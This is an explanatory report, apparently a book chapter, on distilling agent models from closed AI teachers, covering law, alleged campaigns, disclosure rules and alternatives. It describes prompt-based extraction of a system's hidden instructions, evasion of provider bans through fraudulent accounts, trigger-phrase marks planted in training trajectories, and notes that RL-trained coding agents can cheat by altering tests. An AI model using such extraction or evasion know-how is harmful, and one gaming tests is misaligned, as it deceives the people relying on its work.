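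Henderson and Lemley support their case by noting that, as of 2025, model makers had suspended accounts but had never sought damages or a court order under these terms, though they could easily afford lawyers. That is suggestive, but there are other explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. Many of the developers they accuse are in China, where an American judgment is hard to collect. A lawsuit would also let the defendant demand evidence about how the provider detects distillation and what it trained its own model on.

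One American case from that period came close to the subject, though it concerned a system's hidden instructions rather than training a student model on its answers. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued its rival Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used a false identity to get access to OpenEvidence's system and crafted prompts to extract the instructions.

### Trade secrets and computer misuse

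US trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It expressly permits reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it). An ordinary answer from Claude is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret, because Anthropic sends it to the customer, says the customer owns it, and classifies it as the customer's confidential information.

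Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for trade secret protection, because a developer who tricks the model into revealing it takes something the provider tried to keep secret. Deception can also turn lawful study into misappropriation. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to copy a huge number of insurance quotes could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could make the same argument about millions of answers, although a model generates each answer anew rather than drawing it from a secret database, as the insurance site did.

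The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access information don't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. That covers a paying customer who trains a student model on the provider's answers. The position changes once the provider revokes access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A laboratory that opens new accounts under false names each time the provider bans the old ones looks more like Power Ventures than Van Buren.

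Henderson and Lemley expect little from this law or from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on defeating digital locks on copyrighted works. That seems right for people who use honest accounts, but Henderson and Lemley give someone who uses thousands of fraudulent accounts less reason to feel safe from either law.

### Objections from competition law

Clauses that forbid customers to compete invite scrutiny regardless of copyright. Henderson and Lemley think they are even less likely to survive a legal challenge than rules against harmful use, and call them "noxious" as public policy.

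California law, which governs most American customers' contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, voids agreements that keep anyone from engaging in a lawful business. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's supreme court softened this rule for agreements between companies, requiring judges to weigh a restraint's harm to competition against its business justification. A provider would say that rivals can still build models without training on its outputs. A developer would answer that when the few companies with the strongest models all impose the same ban, it has no strong closed model to use as a teacher.

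An older copyright case also favours the developer. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company couldn't enforce its copyright because its licence barred customers from writing competing programs for 99 years. But that defence applies to copyright claims, and a provider suing over distillation would probably claim breach of contract.

Competition law can also help the provider. Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in early 2025 that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. China's unfair-competition law, as revised in 2025, forbids companies from obtaining a rival's data through fraud or by getting around technical protections. In principle, an American provider could try to invoke that law in a Chinese court.

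Henderson and Lemley don't want every restriction to fail, because they worry that providers will lose a means of stopping harmful uses. They would rather have legislators decide which uses to ban than leave that to each company's terms. They advise governments not to rely on the terms until a court rules on a test case.

### The alleged campaigns

Providers have mostly enforced their terms by banning accounts and publishing accusations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

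| Laboratory | Alleged exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

The total averages nearly 700 exchanges per account. MiniMax's share is almost four fifths, and that of DeepSeek, the best known of the three, is about 1%. If each exchange was one request, DeepSeek's share would equal 5,000 agent runs of 30 requests each, two and a half times the 2,000 runs in the earlier example. That is a useful dataset for teaching one skill, but it can't by itself explain a leading general model's abilities. MiniMax's share would equal more than 430,000 such runs.

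Anthropic says it identified the laboratories through IP addresses, request data and signs of their infrastructure. In some cases, it says, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. In Moonshot's case, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's post describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

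The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the US House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs. By September, Anthropic had accused seven companies in the same report that alleged users' conversations had been forwarded.

American companies face similar allegations. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) describes claims that xAI trained coding systems on Claude's outputs for months. xAI allegedly kept getting the outputs after Anthropic cut off its access in January, perhaps through personal accounts and the coding service Blackbox AI. xAI's own terms forbade its customers to use its models' outputs this way.

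### The September advisory

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, took up the accusation in a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

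The figures aren't enough to justify the word "core". DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. A small amount could still matter a great deal, because late-stage training uses far less data and has a large effect on how well a model reasons and acts. But the agencies would need to show how the distilled data affected the models, which token counts don't measure.

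Some of the details are also wrong or badly explained. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Those two American models came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, so the original versions can't have learned from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek later updated both V3 and R1, and the agencies may have meant the updated versions.

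The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released under the Apache licence, so training on its outputs breaks no ban on competing models. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was released on 9 June 2026 and was offline from 12 June to 1 July, and people were already arguing about Kimi K3's origins in July. Moonshot would have had to work quickly, though Anthropic's account of MiniMax suggests that a prepared laboratory can do so.

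The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and to share what they find. They also recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A developer flagged by mistake would have the same complaint that Fable 5's users had about its hidden limits.

### Congress and Beijing

An advisory creates no new offence, and the agencies describe the conduct mainly as a violation of the companies' terms. Two bills introduced in 2025, after R1's success, aimed at Chinese AI products more broadly. Senator Josh Hawley's bill would have banned importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. The No Adversarial AI Act would have kept federal agencies from using models made in China and other rival countries. Neither would have settled whether a hospital or start-up in the United States may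 train on a closed model's answers. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress begins in early January 2027.

Such measures would work very differently from a contract. A ban on using Chinese models restricts the student model's customers, who may know nothing about its teacher. It also applies whether or not a particular model was distilled, so no one has to prove that it was.

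The Chinese investigation of Moonshot and DeepSeek concerns users' data that may have reached Anthropic, not distillation itself. Beijing has a reason to stop surveillance footage from reaching an American company but little reason to enforce that company's ban on competition.

### "You did it first"

Many people find it hard to sympathise with the providers, who trained their own models on books, articles and websites without asking the authors. Henderson and Lemley point out that these companies now want to stop others from doing the same to them.

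Providers answer that the law treats their own training differently from distillation. They say that learning from published text is fair use, an exception in US copyright law, while distillers break a contract they accepted and often lie about who they are. Anthropic partly won on fair use in June 2025, after book authors had sued it. Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

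The ruling is awkward for a provider that objects to distillation. Alsup compared the authors' fear of competing works to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing writers. A distiller could make the same comparison to defend training a student model on Claude's outputs. Alsup also dismissed X's claims against Bright Data.

In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had copied users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms of service. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law displaced Reddit's claims. A developer accused of breaking Anthropic's own terms would probably start with the same argument.

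Anthropic also justifies the ban on its help page by saying that a student trained on Claude's outputs won't have Claude's safeguards, and that Anthropic can't see how anyone uses it. This is a real concern for a model that can write attack software, but the clause restricts models based on whether they compete, not on how dangerous they are. It bans a competitor with excellent safeguards, yet allows a careless developer to train any model that doesn't compete, unless another rule forbids it. The providers' strongest complaint is about the use of false names and banned accounts, which would be wrong whether or not the provider had paid for the text it trained on.

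## What users of the student are told about its teacher

A company that buys a finished agent has no contract with the teacher's provider and usually sees only the agent's answers. It may still have good reasons to ask which model the agent learned from.

### Why a buyer would want to know

Suppose researchers find that a popular model often confuses two drugs with similar names. Hospitals that use the model directly can add a check. A hospital whose letter-writing agent learned from that model needs the same check, because a student learns its teacher's mistakes along with its skills. But the hospital won't know it needs the check unless the agent's developer named the teacher.

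Two products can also share a weakness that neither vendor knows about. An insurer might buy agents from two companies and have one check the other's work. If each gets 5% of claims wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 25 claims in 10,000. If both learned from the same teacher, and half of each agent's errors are the same mistakes inherited from it, both will be wrong on at least 250, so the second agent will miss at least half of the first one's errors.

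Test scores are another reason to name the teacher. A developer can truthfully say that its student never trained on a public test, even if the teacher was trained on the answers and its outputs included some of them. A buyer who knows the teacher's name can at least check whether the test was published before the teacher was released. The name also helps a buyer judge the risk of a dispute over the teacher's terms, and a military contractor may need to know whether an agent was trained on Claude's outputs.

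### The European form

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, here the student's developer, to publish a summary of its training content when placing it on the European market. This applies to free and open models too. The developer must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission gives distillation as one reason for the form, arguing that the form could help companies see how others have used their models and avoid becoming locked in.

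Section 2.5 of the form covers training "directly on the outputs of another AI model, in particular through model distillation". The developer states whether it created such data, or had someone create it, and whether the data is text, images, video or audio. It must "specify the general-purpose AI model(s) used to generate the synthetic data", if they are on the market, and link to those models' own summaries where they exist. For any other model, including an unreleased one of its own, the developer need only give "information", which may include a general description of that model's training data.

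This is the most direct legal question about a teacher's identity, but a developer can fill in the form correctly and still leave the teacher out:

- If the developer downloads trajectories that someone else has published, it reports them as a public dataset. It has to name the dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.
- If it buys transcripts from a data vendor, as Anthropic alleges SenseTime did, it has to name the collection only if its existence is publicly known.
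- If it uses a closed model only to clean or enrich data, Section 2.5 doesn't apply. That probably covers the way Slinko and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to find harmful steps, though feedback that a model gives during reinforcement learning does count.

The form also doesn't require disclosure of how much data came from each teacher, only the total size of the training data, in three very broad bands. Maynard compared eleven summaries and found GPT-5.5 in the same band as an open model with three billion weights.

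A chain of models raises a harder problem. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert describes a developer who uses GPT to make training data for a small model that converts PDFs to clean text, then trains a third model on the large amount of text the small model produces. Lambert asks whether the third model is distilled from GPT. Under the European form, the developer would report the PDF converter as a source for the third model, but GPT would appear only if the developer mentioned it when describing how the converter was trained.

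### Who has to fill it in

Most distilled agents fall outside the European rule because their developers start from someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for a summary only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original model.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the version with 4 billion weights took roughly

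6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations,

and a third of that is 2.9 × 10²³. The 2,000 runs in the earlier example hold 90 million tokens. Training the same model on them once takes

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The developer would have to do about 130,000 times as much training before the duty applied. A laboratory that trains a general model from scratch has to publish a summary, but a start-up that uses GPT to help turn Qwen into a support agent almost certainly doesn't.

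The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's AI Office could start enforcing the rule in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information to model companies on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can check whether a company has filled in the form properly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

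### California's law

California's AB 2013 covers many more developers. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California must post a description of its training data. The law applies regardless of company size and also covers people who substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning it. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) advises companies that materially modify other firms' models to check whether the law applies to them. The start-up with the Qwen support agent would probably have to comply. A hospital that builds an agent only for its medical staff would not, because the law doesn't count those staff as members of the public.

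But the law requires much less disclosure about the teacher. The current text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve topics. The last is whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". A developer can just answer yes. It may also explain why it needed the synthetic data, but it doesn't have to name the model that produced it.

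Another topic is "the sources or owners of the datasets". OpenAI's terms make the customer the owner of the output, so a developer could list itself as the owner and be literally correct, even though a reader might expect to see the teacher listed as a source.

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. xAI has challenged the law as compelled speech and argues that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the law requires companies to give information to potential buyers, which courts treat as commercial speech and protect less strongly. According to MLex (2026), Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing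 on the merits", but not a likelihood.

A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The duty to publish remains in force while the appeal is pending.

### What developers disclose in practice

The broadest survey is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), which scores 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. The average fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because Wan and colleagues replaced many of the questions and added new companies, but some companies also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

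One point concerns the models that a company's flagship model derives from, including any teacher, and another concerns its five largest sources of synthetic data. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 overall. Many students start from these companies' open-weight models, so a developer who names the teacher may still be unable to tell users much about the student's origins.

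In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no European summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model. For clarity and completeness on synthetic data, three of the five scored 100%, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 60%, and Phi-4 scored 9%. A summary can score 100% without naming a teacher, because the scoring skips questions that don't apply and a clear "no" can be enough. Microsoft answered a question about public data with the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

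By August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported a much higher count. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, complained of vague language and found that no company had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the form explicitly requires this. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists Claude Opus 4.6 among the models for which the lab couldn't find a summary, so a developer who used that model as a teacher would have had no summary to link to.

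Two documents show the difference between naming a teacher and saying only that there was one. In 2025 Nvidia released a large post-training dataset for its Llama-Nemotron models, with a card describing how it was made. In September 2026 OpenAI filed its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* on the European form.

| Line | Nvidia's dataset card | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers named | DeepSeek-R1, Mixtral-8x22B and several Llama and Qwen2.5 models | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 |
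| Teachers mentioned but not named | None | "specialized internal and third-party models" |
| Amount from each teacher | Number of samples | Not given |
| Source of the tasks | Public collections and generated prompts | Not given for the synthetic data |
| Filters | Removal of inconsistent prompts and ones with easily guessed answers, among others | Filtering for quality and safety, in general terms |
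| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, by downloading the data | No |

OpenAI's answer may comply with the rule, because the form requires names only for general-purpose models on the market and OpenAI calls the third-party models specialised. But readers can't tell whose models they are, and OpenAI writes "including" before the three GPT models, so that list may be incomplete. OpenAI gives no links to the older models' summaries, although Maynard's comparison includes one for GPT-5.5.

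The Californian statements reveal even less. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems at once and has one sentence on the subject: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) reveals slightly more. It lists "synthetic distilled data" as a source of the company's own datasets, which shows that a teacher existed.

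### Why developers keep quiet

Nvidia took little legal risk in being open about its teachers, because they were open-weight models and most of their licences allow use as teachers. Lambert describes the later Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and says the Olmo models he works on learned from both open and closed models.

A developer who writes "trained on 5,000 Claude trajectories" on a product's model card gives Anthropic evidence that it can use in a dispute over its ban on training competing models. Competitors may have also trained on Claude trajectories without disclosing it, which is less risky because outsiders can rarely prove where a student's training data came from.

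In practice, the danger has been small so far. Lambert knows of only one prominent case, before the recent Chinese ones, in which a provider restricted a company's account. He also thinks most start-ups and research groups have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. If so, very few of them say so publicly. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk first replied that AI companies generally distil one another, then said "Partly" when pressed for a yes.

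Under the European rule, a laboratory that trained a general model on GPT's answers in breach of OpenAI's terms must either name GPT on the form, which admits the breach, or leave it out and risk a fine. Providers such as OpenAI could reduce the risk of disclosing by promising not to use such disclosures against small or non-competing developers. A developer can also tell a buyer privately which teacher it used and promise in the contract that the information is correct, but that doesn't inform the people who use the buyer's product.

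### Identifying the teacher from the student

When a developer says nothing about a teacher, outsiders sometimes look for evidence in the student's behaviour. The best-known clue is a model that gives the wrong name. In a widely shared test in December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 called itself ChatGPT in five of eight answers, and many people took this as proof of distillation.

A model's claim to be ChatGPT is weak evidence that ChatGPT was its teacher. The web has been full of ChatGPT transcripts since 2022, so a model trained on ordinary web pages can learn to introduce itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, saying that some of the web pages it had trained on contained many answers from OpenAI's models. A company can also give a model any name in the hidden instructions that precede each conversation.

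In 2024 Kun Li and colleagues asked 27 models about their identity and compared the answers with the models' documentation. Seven models got their identity wrong. They then compared the models' outputs and concluded that the confusion came from invention rather than copying. If they are right, a model can give the wrong name without any copying, as all seven did.

A model that calls itself by the wrong name gives only weak evidence about its teacher. Suppose that half of all students distilled from GPT call themselves ChatGPT, and that a quarter of other models do too. If you put the chance that a model had learned from GPT at 30%, hearing it call itself ChatGPT should raise that to about 46%. A correct name is even weaker evidence, because a developer can use a simple search to delete every mention of "Claude" from the trajectories.

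Writing style is harder to remove. In 2025, Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five commercial chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the classifier was tested on text from those five models, not from students trained on their output.

Somin Wadhwa and colleagues worked on a harder problem the same year: identifying a student's teacher from a list of candidates. Shared words and phrases were unreliable clues. Patterns in the order of parts of speech, such as how often an adjective follows a particular sequence of words, worked better because students tended to use the same patterns as their teachers. The method always names a candidate, so if the real teacher isn't on the list, it will name the one with the most similar style. Its accuracy on lists that include the teacher therefore doesn't show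 how often it would name the wrong model in practice.

A provider can get stronger evidence by planting a mark in advance. Xu, He and Fung (2026) tested this in *REDACT* by adding a harmless habit to some agent trajectories, together with a phrase that later triggers it. The habit could be a fixed action at the start and end of a task, for example, or an unnecessary check of the computer's settings. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 students with 4 and 8 billion weights on the marked trajectories, then gave them the phrase and looked for the habit in their actions. For habits that don't depend on earlier results, the test detected 93.6% to 100% of the students trained on marked data, with false alarms in at most 1.9% of cases.

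Those figures are good, but they wouldn't support mass screening. If a provider tested 100 agents and one had learned from its model, it should expect about two false alarms along with the one correct detection. Xu and colleagues measured false alarms on the original Qwen models, but a student of another careful teacher might check the computer's settings more often than those models do and be flagged for it. Their method was also designed for people who publish their agents' trajectories and can edit them first. A provider of a closed teacher would have to make the model perform the extra actions on the customer's machine, at the customer's expense.

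Watermarks in ordinary text can survive training too. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could detect a statistical watermark in a student when as little as 5% of its training text carried it. Leyi Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that a developer could remove these inherited watermarks, for example by having another model paraphrase the text before training.

Even a perfect watermark would help the provider more than the student's users, because only someone who knows the secret phrase or key can test for it. A hospital that wants to know which model its agent learned from would still have to ask the developer.

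### A minimum record

A developer could answer most of a buyer's questions with five entries. The harness already saves much of this information if the developer follows the precautions against unannounced changes.

| Entry | What the developer should write down | What a buyer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The exact model ID and the service that supplied it, and the same for any model that graded, corrected or rewrote the runs | Look up known faults and see whether two products share a teacher |
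| Dates | The first and last day of recording | Compare them with the provider's announced changes and with the release dates of tests |
| Terms | The title and date of the terms in force, and any written permission | Judge the risk of a dispute |
| Filters | The rules for rejecting runs, the number before and after, and how the developer removed personal data | See what kinds of failure or data may remain |
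| Tasks | Where the tasks came from, whether they involved real people's records, and which public tests the developer checked for overlap | Judge privacy and the value of the test scores |

The dates when the teacher was used matter as well as its name. If an agent for AI research learned from Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a buyer would need the date to know that Anthropic's hidden limits may have affected the training data.

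## Open-weight teachers and other ways to do without a closed one

A developer has three main alternatives to a closed teacher. They can run an open-weight teacher on their own machines, train the student on its own successful runs, or use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Many projects combine them.

### An open-weight teacher on the developer's own machines

The training recipe barely changes with an open-weight teacher. The harness sends its requests to the developer's own server and saves the trajectories as before. The files and passwords that the agent reads stay on the developer's systems, so a provider's storage rules no longer matter. The developer can also read the teacher's full reasoning and train the student on its token probabilities.

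Developers get these privacy benefits only if they run the model themselves. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 685 billion weights, which take up about 685 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than one graphics processor can hold. Developers who rent access from a hosting company send that company everything the agent reads.

A teacher running on the developer's own server may still have memorised personal data and may write it into trajectories. The developer usually can't check, because few companies publish the training data along with the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin as model families that do come with their data and code. They are much smaller than the leading open-weight models,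 so a developer who wants a fully documented teacher generally has to accept a weaker one.

### Is the strongest agent the best teacher?

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, tested whether a stronger agent makes a better teacher. They turned real technical problems from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, into command-line tasks with automatic tests. Four teachers attempted the tasks in the same harness: the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.AI's GLM-5.

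For the comparison, they kept about 8,100 tasks that all four teachers had solved. They trained Qwen3 students with 8 and 32 billion weights on each teacher's runs, then tested them three times on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of 89 command-line tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per training run | 8-billion student | 32-billion student |
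|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Before training, the students scored 2.5% and 3.4%. Claude was by far the strongest agent but the worst teacher for both students. The best teacher was DeepSeek, the weakest agent.

Yang and colleagues checked whether DeepSeek taught better just because its runs were longer. They had DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each, then trained students on either its shortest or its longest successful runs. The larger student scored 13.9% with the shortest runs and 12.7% with the longest. To check whether students were learning from DeepSeek's recoveries from mistakes, they kept only 1,700 tasks on which no teacher had triggered an error message. DeepSeek's student still scored highest, at 19.1%,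 compared with 10.5% for Claude's student.

Their own explanation is that DeepSeek looks before it acts. It lists a folder before creating a file there, or reads a script before running it, and the student picks up the habit. They measured this with the targeted observation ratio:

TOR = actions that follow a look at the same file or folder / all actions

If an agent edits two files and has read only one of them first, its ratio is 50%. DeepSeek's was 13.4% and Claude's 2.5%. Leaving DeepSeek's inspection steps out of the training loss lowered the larger student's score from 20.6% to 13.8%. Some of that drop must come from the student having fewer steps to learn from. In a fairer test that left out equal numbers of steps, omitting relevant inspections lowered the score to 17.2%, and omitting irrelevant ones lowered it to 19.7%.

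The larger student learned even from DeepSeek's failures. It scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 failed DeepSeek runs, slightly more than after training on 8,100 successful Claude runs. The smaller student scored only 3.5% with the failed runs, so training on failures probably isn't a good way to train small models.

Telling Claude to inspect the relevant files thoroughly before changing anything raised its ratio to 6.6% and the larger student's score to 19.5%. That closed about four fifths of the gap with DeepSeek. Much of Claude's weakness as a teacher therefore came from how it worked by default, which a developer can change with two lines of instructions. With those instructions, Claude itself also solved more of the full task set, 95.4% instead of 88.7%.

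This comparison does not establish that weaker agents generally teach better. The five-point gap between the best and worst larger students amounts to four or five of the 89 test tasks, although chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, because DeepSeek came first for both student sizes and on the error-free tasks. Using only tasks that every teacher had solved also removed a strong teacher's main advantage, its ability to supply successful runs on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the tasks, so it may have found them unusually easy and finished them in a few confident steps that taught the students little.

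The final student models were trained on about 15,300 DeepSeek runs and no Claude runs, and the larger one scored 24.3%. But Yang and colleagues still depended on a closed model to create the tasks. The tasks came from public questions, so the privacy risk was small. A developer who wanted to avoid closed models altogether would need another source of tasks.

### Kimi K2.5 as a teacher of office software

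In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that use a mouse and keyboard. They built more than 10,000 tasks in 200 programs, including medical imaging and accounting software. Before the main training run, they compared five teachers on four of the programs, scoring partial success out of 100.

| Teacher | Qwen2.5-3B student | Qwen3-VL-2B student | Teacher's own score |
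|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | 25.3 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 19.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8 | 17.5 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3 | 16.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0 | 15.8 | 39.3 |

Kimi K2.5, the only open-weight teacher, produced the best student in both cases. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest this may be because Kimi shows its full reasoning and the others don't. That explanation fits Yang and colleagues' results less well, because their harness made every teacher write out an analysis and a plan.

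In the CoT-Proxy experiments, by contrast, students learned more from GPT-5.6 Luna's actions alone than from the full reasoning of an open teacher, Qwen3.6-27B. But Qwen3.6-27B is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.5. Developers can't rely on a teacher's score or its openness to predict how well it will teach. They can find out cheaply by training small students on a few hundred runs from each candidate, as Aggarwal and colleagues did on a small scale.

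The main training run used about 2,000 successful Kimi runs. The student with 2 billion weights went from completing 1.6% of the test tasks to 4.4%, slightly more than an untrained model twice its size. Kimi itself completed 12.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash 22.6%. The trained student is still too unreliable for office work.

The student also struggled with unfamiliar programs. When trained on a quarter or half of the programs, it achieved 65% to 87% of the full gain on those programs but only 22% to 27% on the rest. A hospital couldn't expect a student trained on other companies' software to handle its own records system well.

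This project also used closed models for much of the work other than teaching. Claude installed the programs and wrote the first tasks, Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the others, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the results from screenshots. If a hospital copied the whole set-up with real patient records, the grader's provider would see those records even though the teacher's provider didn't.

### Learning from the student's own successes

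In self-training, the student attempts each task several times, a checker discards the failed attempts, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the rest. The process then repeats with the improved student. Eric Zelikman and colleagues popularised this approach for reasoning in 2022 with a method called STaR.

If the student solves a task with probability p, eight attempts produce 8p successful runs on average. That is about seven runs when p = 0.9, fewer than one when p = 0.1, and none when the student cannot solve the task. Without a cap on the number of runs per task, the student mostly practises what it can already do.

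Self-training works best when the student already succeeds fairly often, which limits how far it can go. In 2024 Ajay Patel and colleagues had a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters improve itself on WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites. The model completed 31% more tasks than before, but its success rate rose only from about 7% to about 9%.

An open-weight teacher can correct a student's mistakes during training. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama 2 model attempt household, shopping and science tasks. Whenever it made a mistake, the open-weight Qwen1.5-110B explained the mistake and supplied a better action. The researchers kept 708 successful runs with corrections and left the mistaken steps out of the loss. The student did better on all three kinds of task than one trained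 on a larger set of expert runs alone. But the student had first been trained on examples with reasoning written by GPT-4, so this method also began with a closed model.

### Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

Self-training ignores failed runs, whereas reinforcement learning also makes the actions in them less likely. In a common version, the student attempts one task several times and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ. Training then weights the attempt by its advantage:

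Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the task.

Reinforcement learning suits coding because tests can supply the reward. In July 2025 the research project Agentica and the hosting company Together AI trained DeepSWE, a coding agent, from Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning on about 4,500 software tasks, without any trajectories from a teacher. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. An agent trained this way can learn to cheat, for example by changing the tests instead of fixing the bug, so developers have to block its access to the tests.

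Open-ended work has no such tests. *O-Researcher* (Yao et al., 2026) trained an open-weight Qwen model with 72 billion weights to write research reports, first by imitation of about 3,500 trajectories and then by reinforcement learning. A language model's rating of the report made up 60% of the reward, and automatic checks of the format and the number of searches made up the rest.

| Model | Report quality | Citation accuracy (%) | Effective citations |
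|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 33.38 | 44.27 | 8.96 |
| After imitation | 46.24 | 29.13 | 22.63 |
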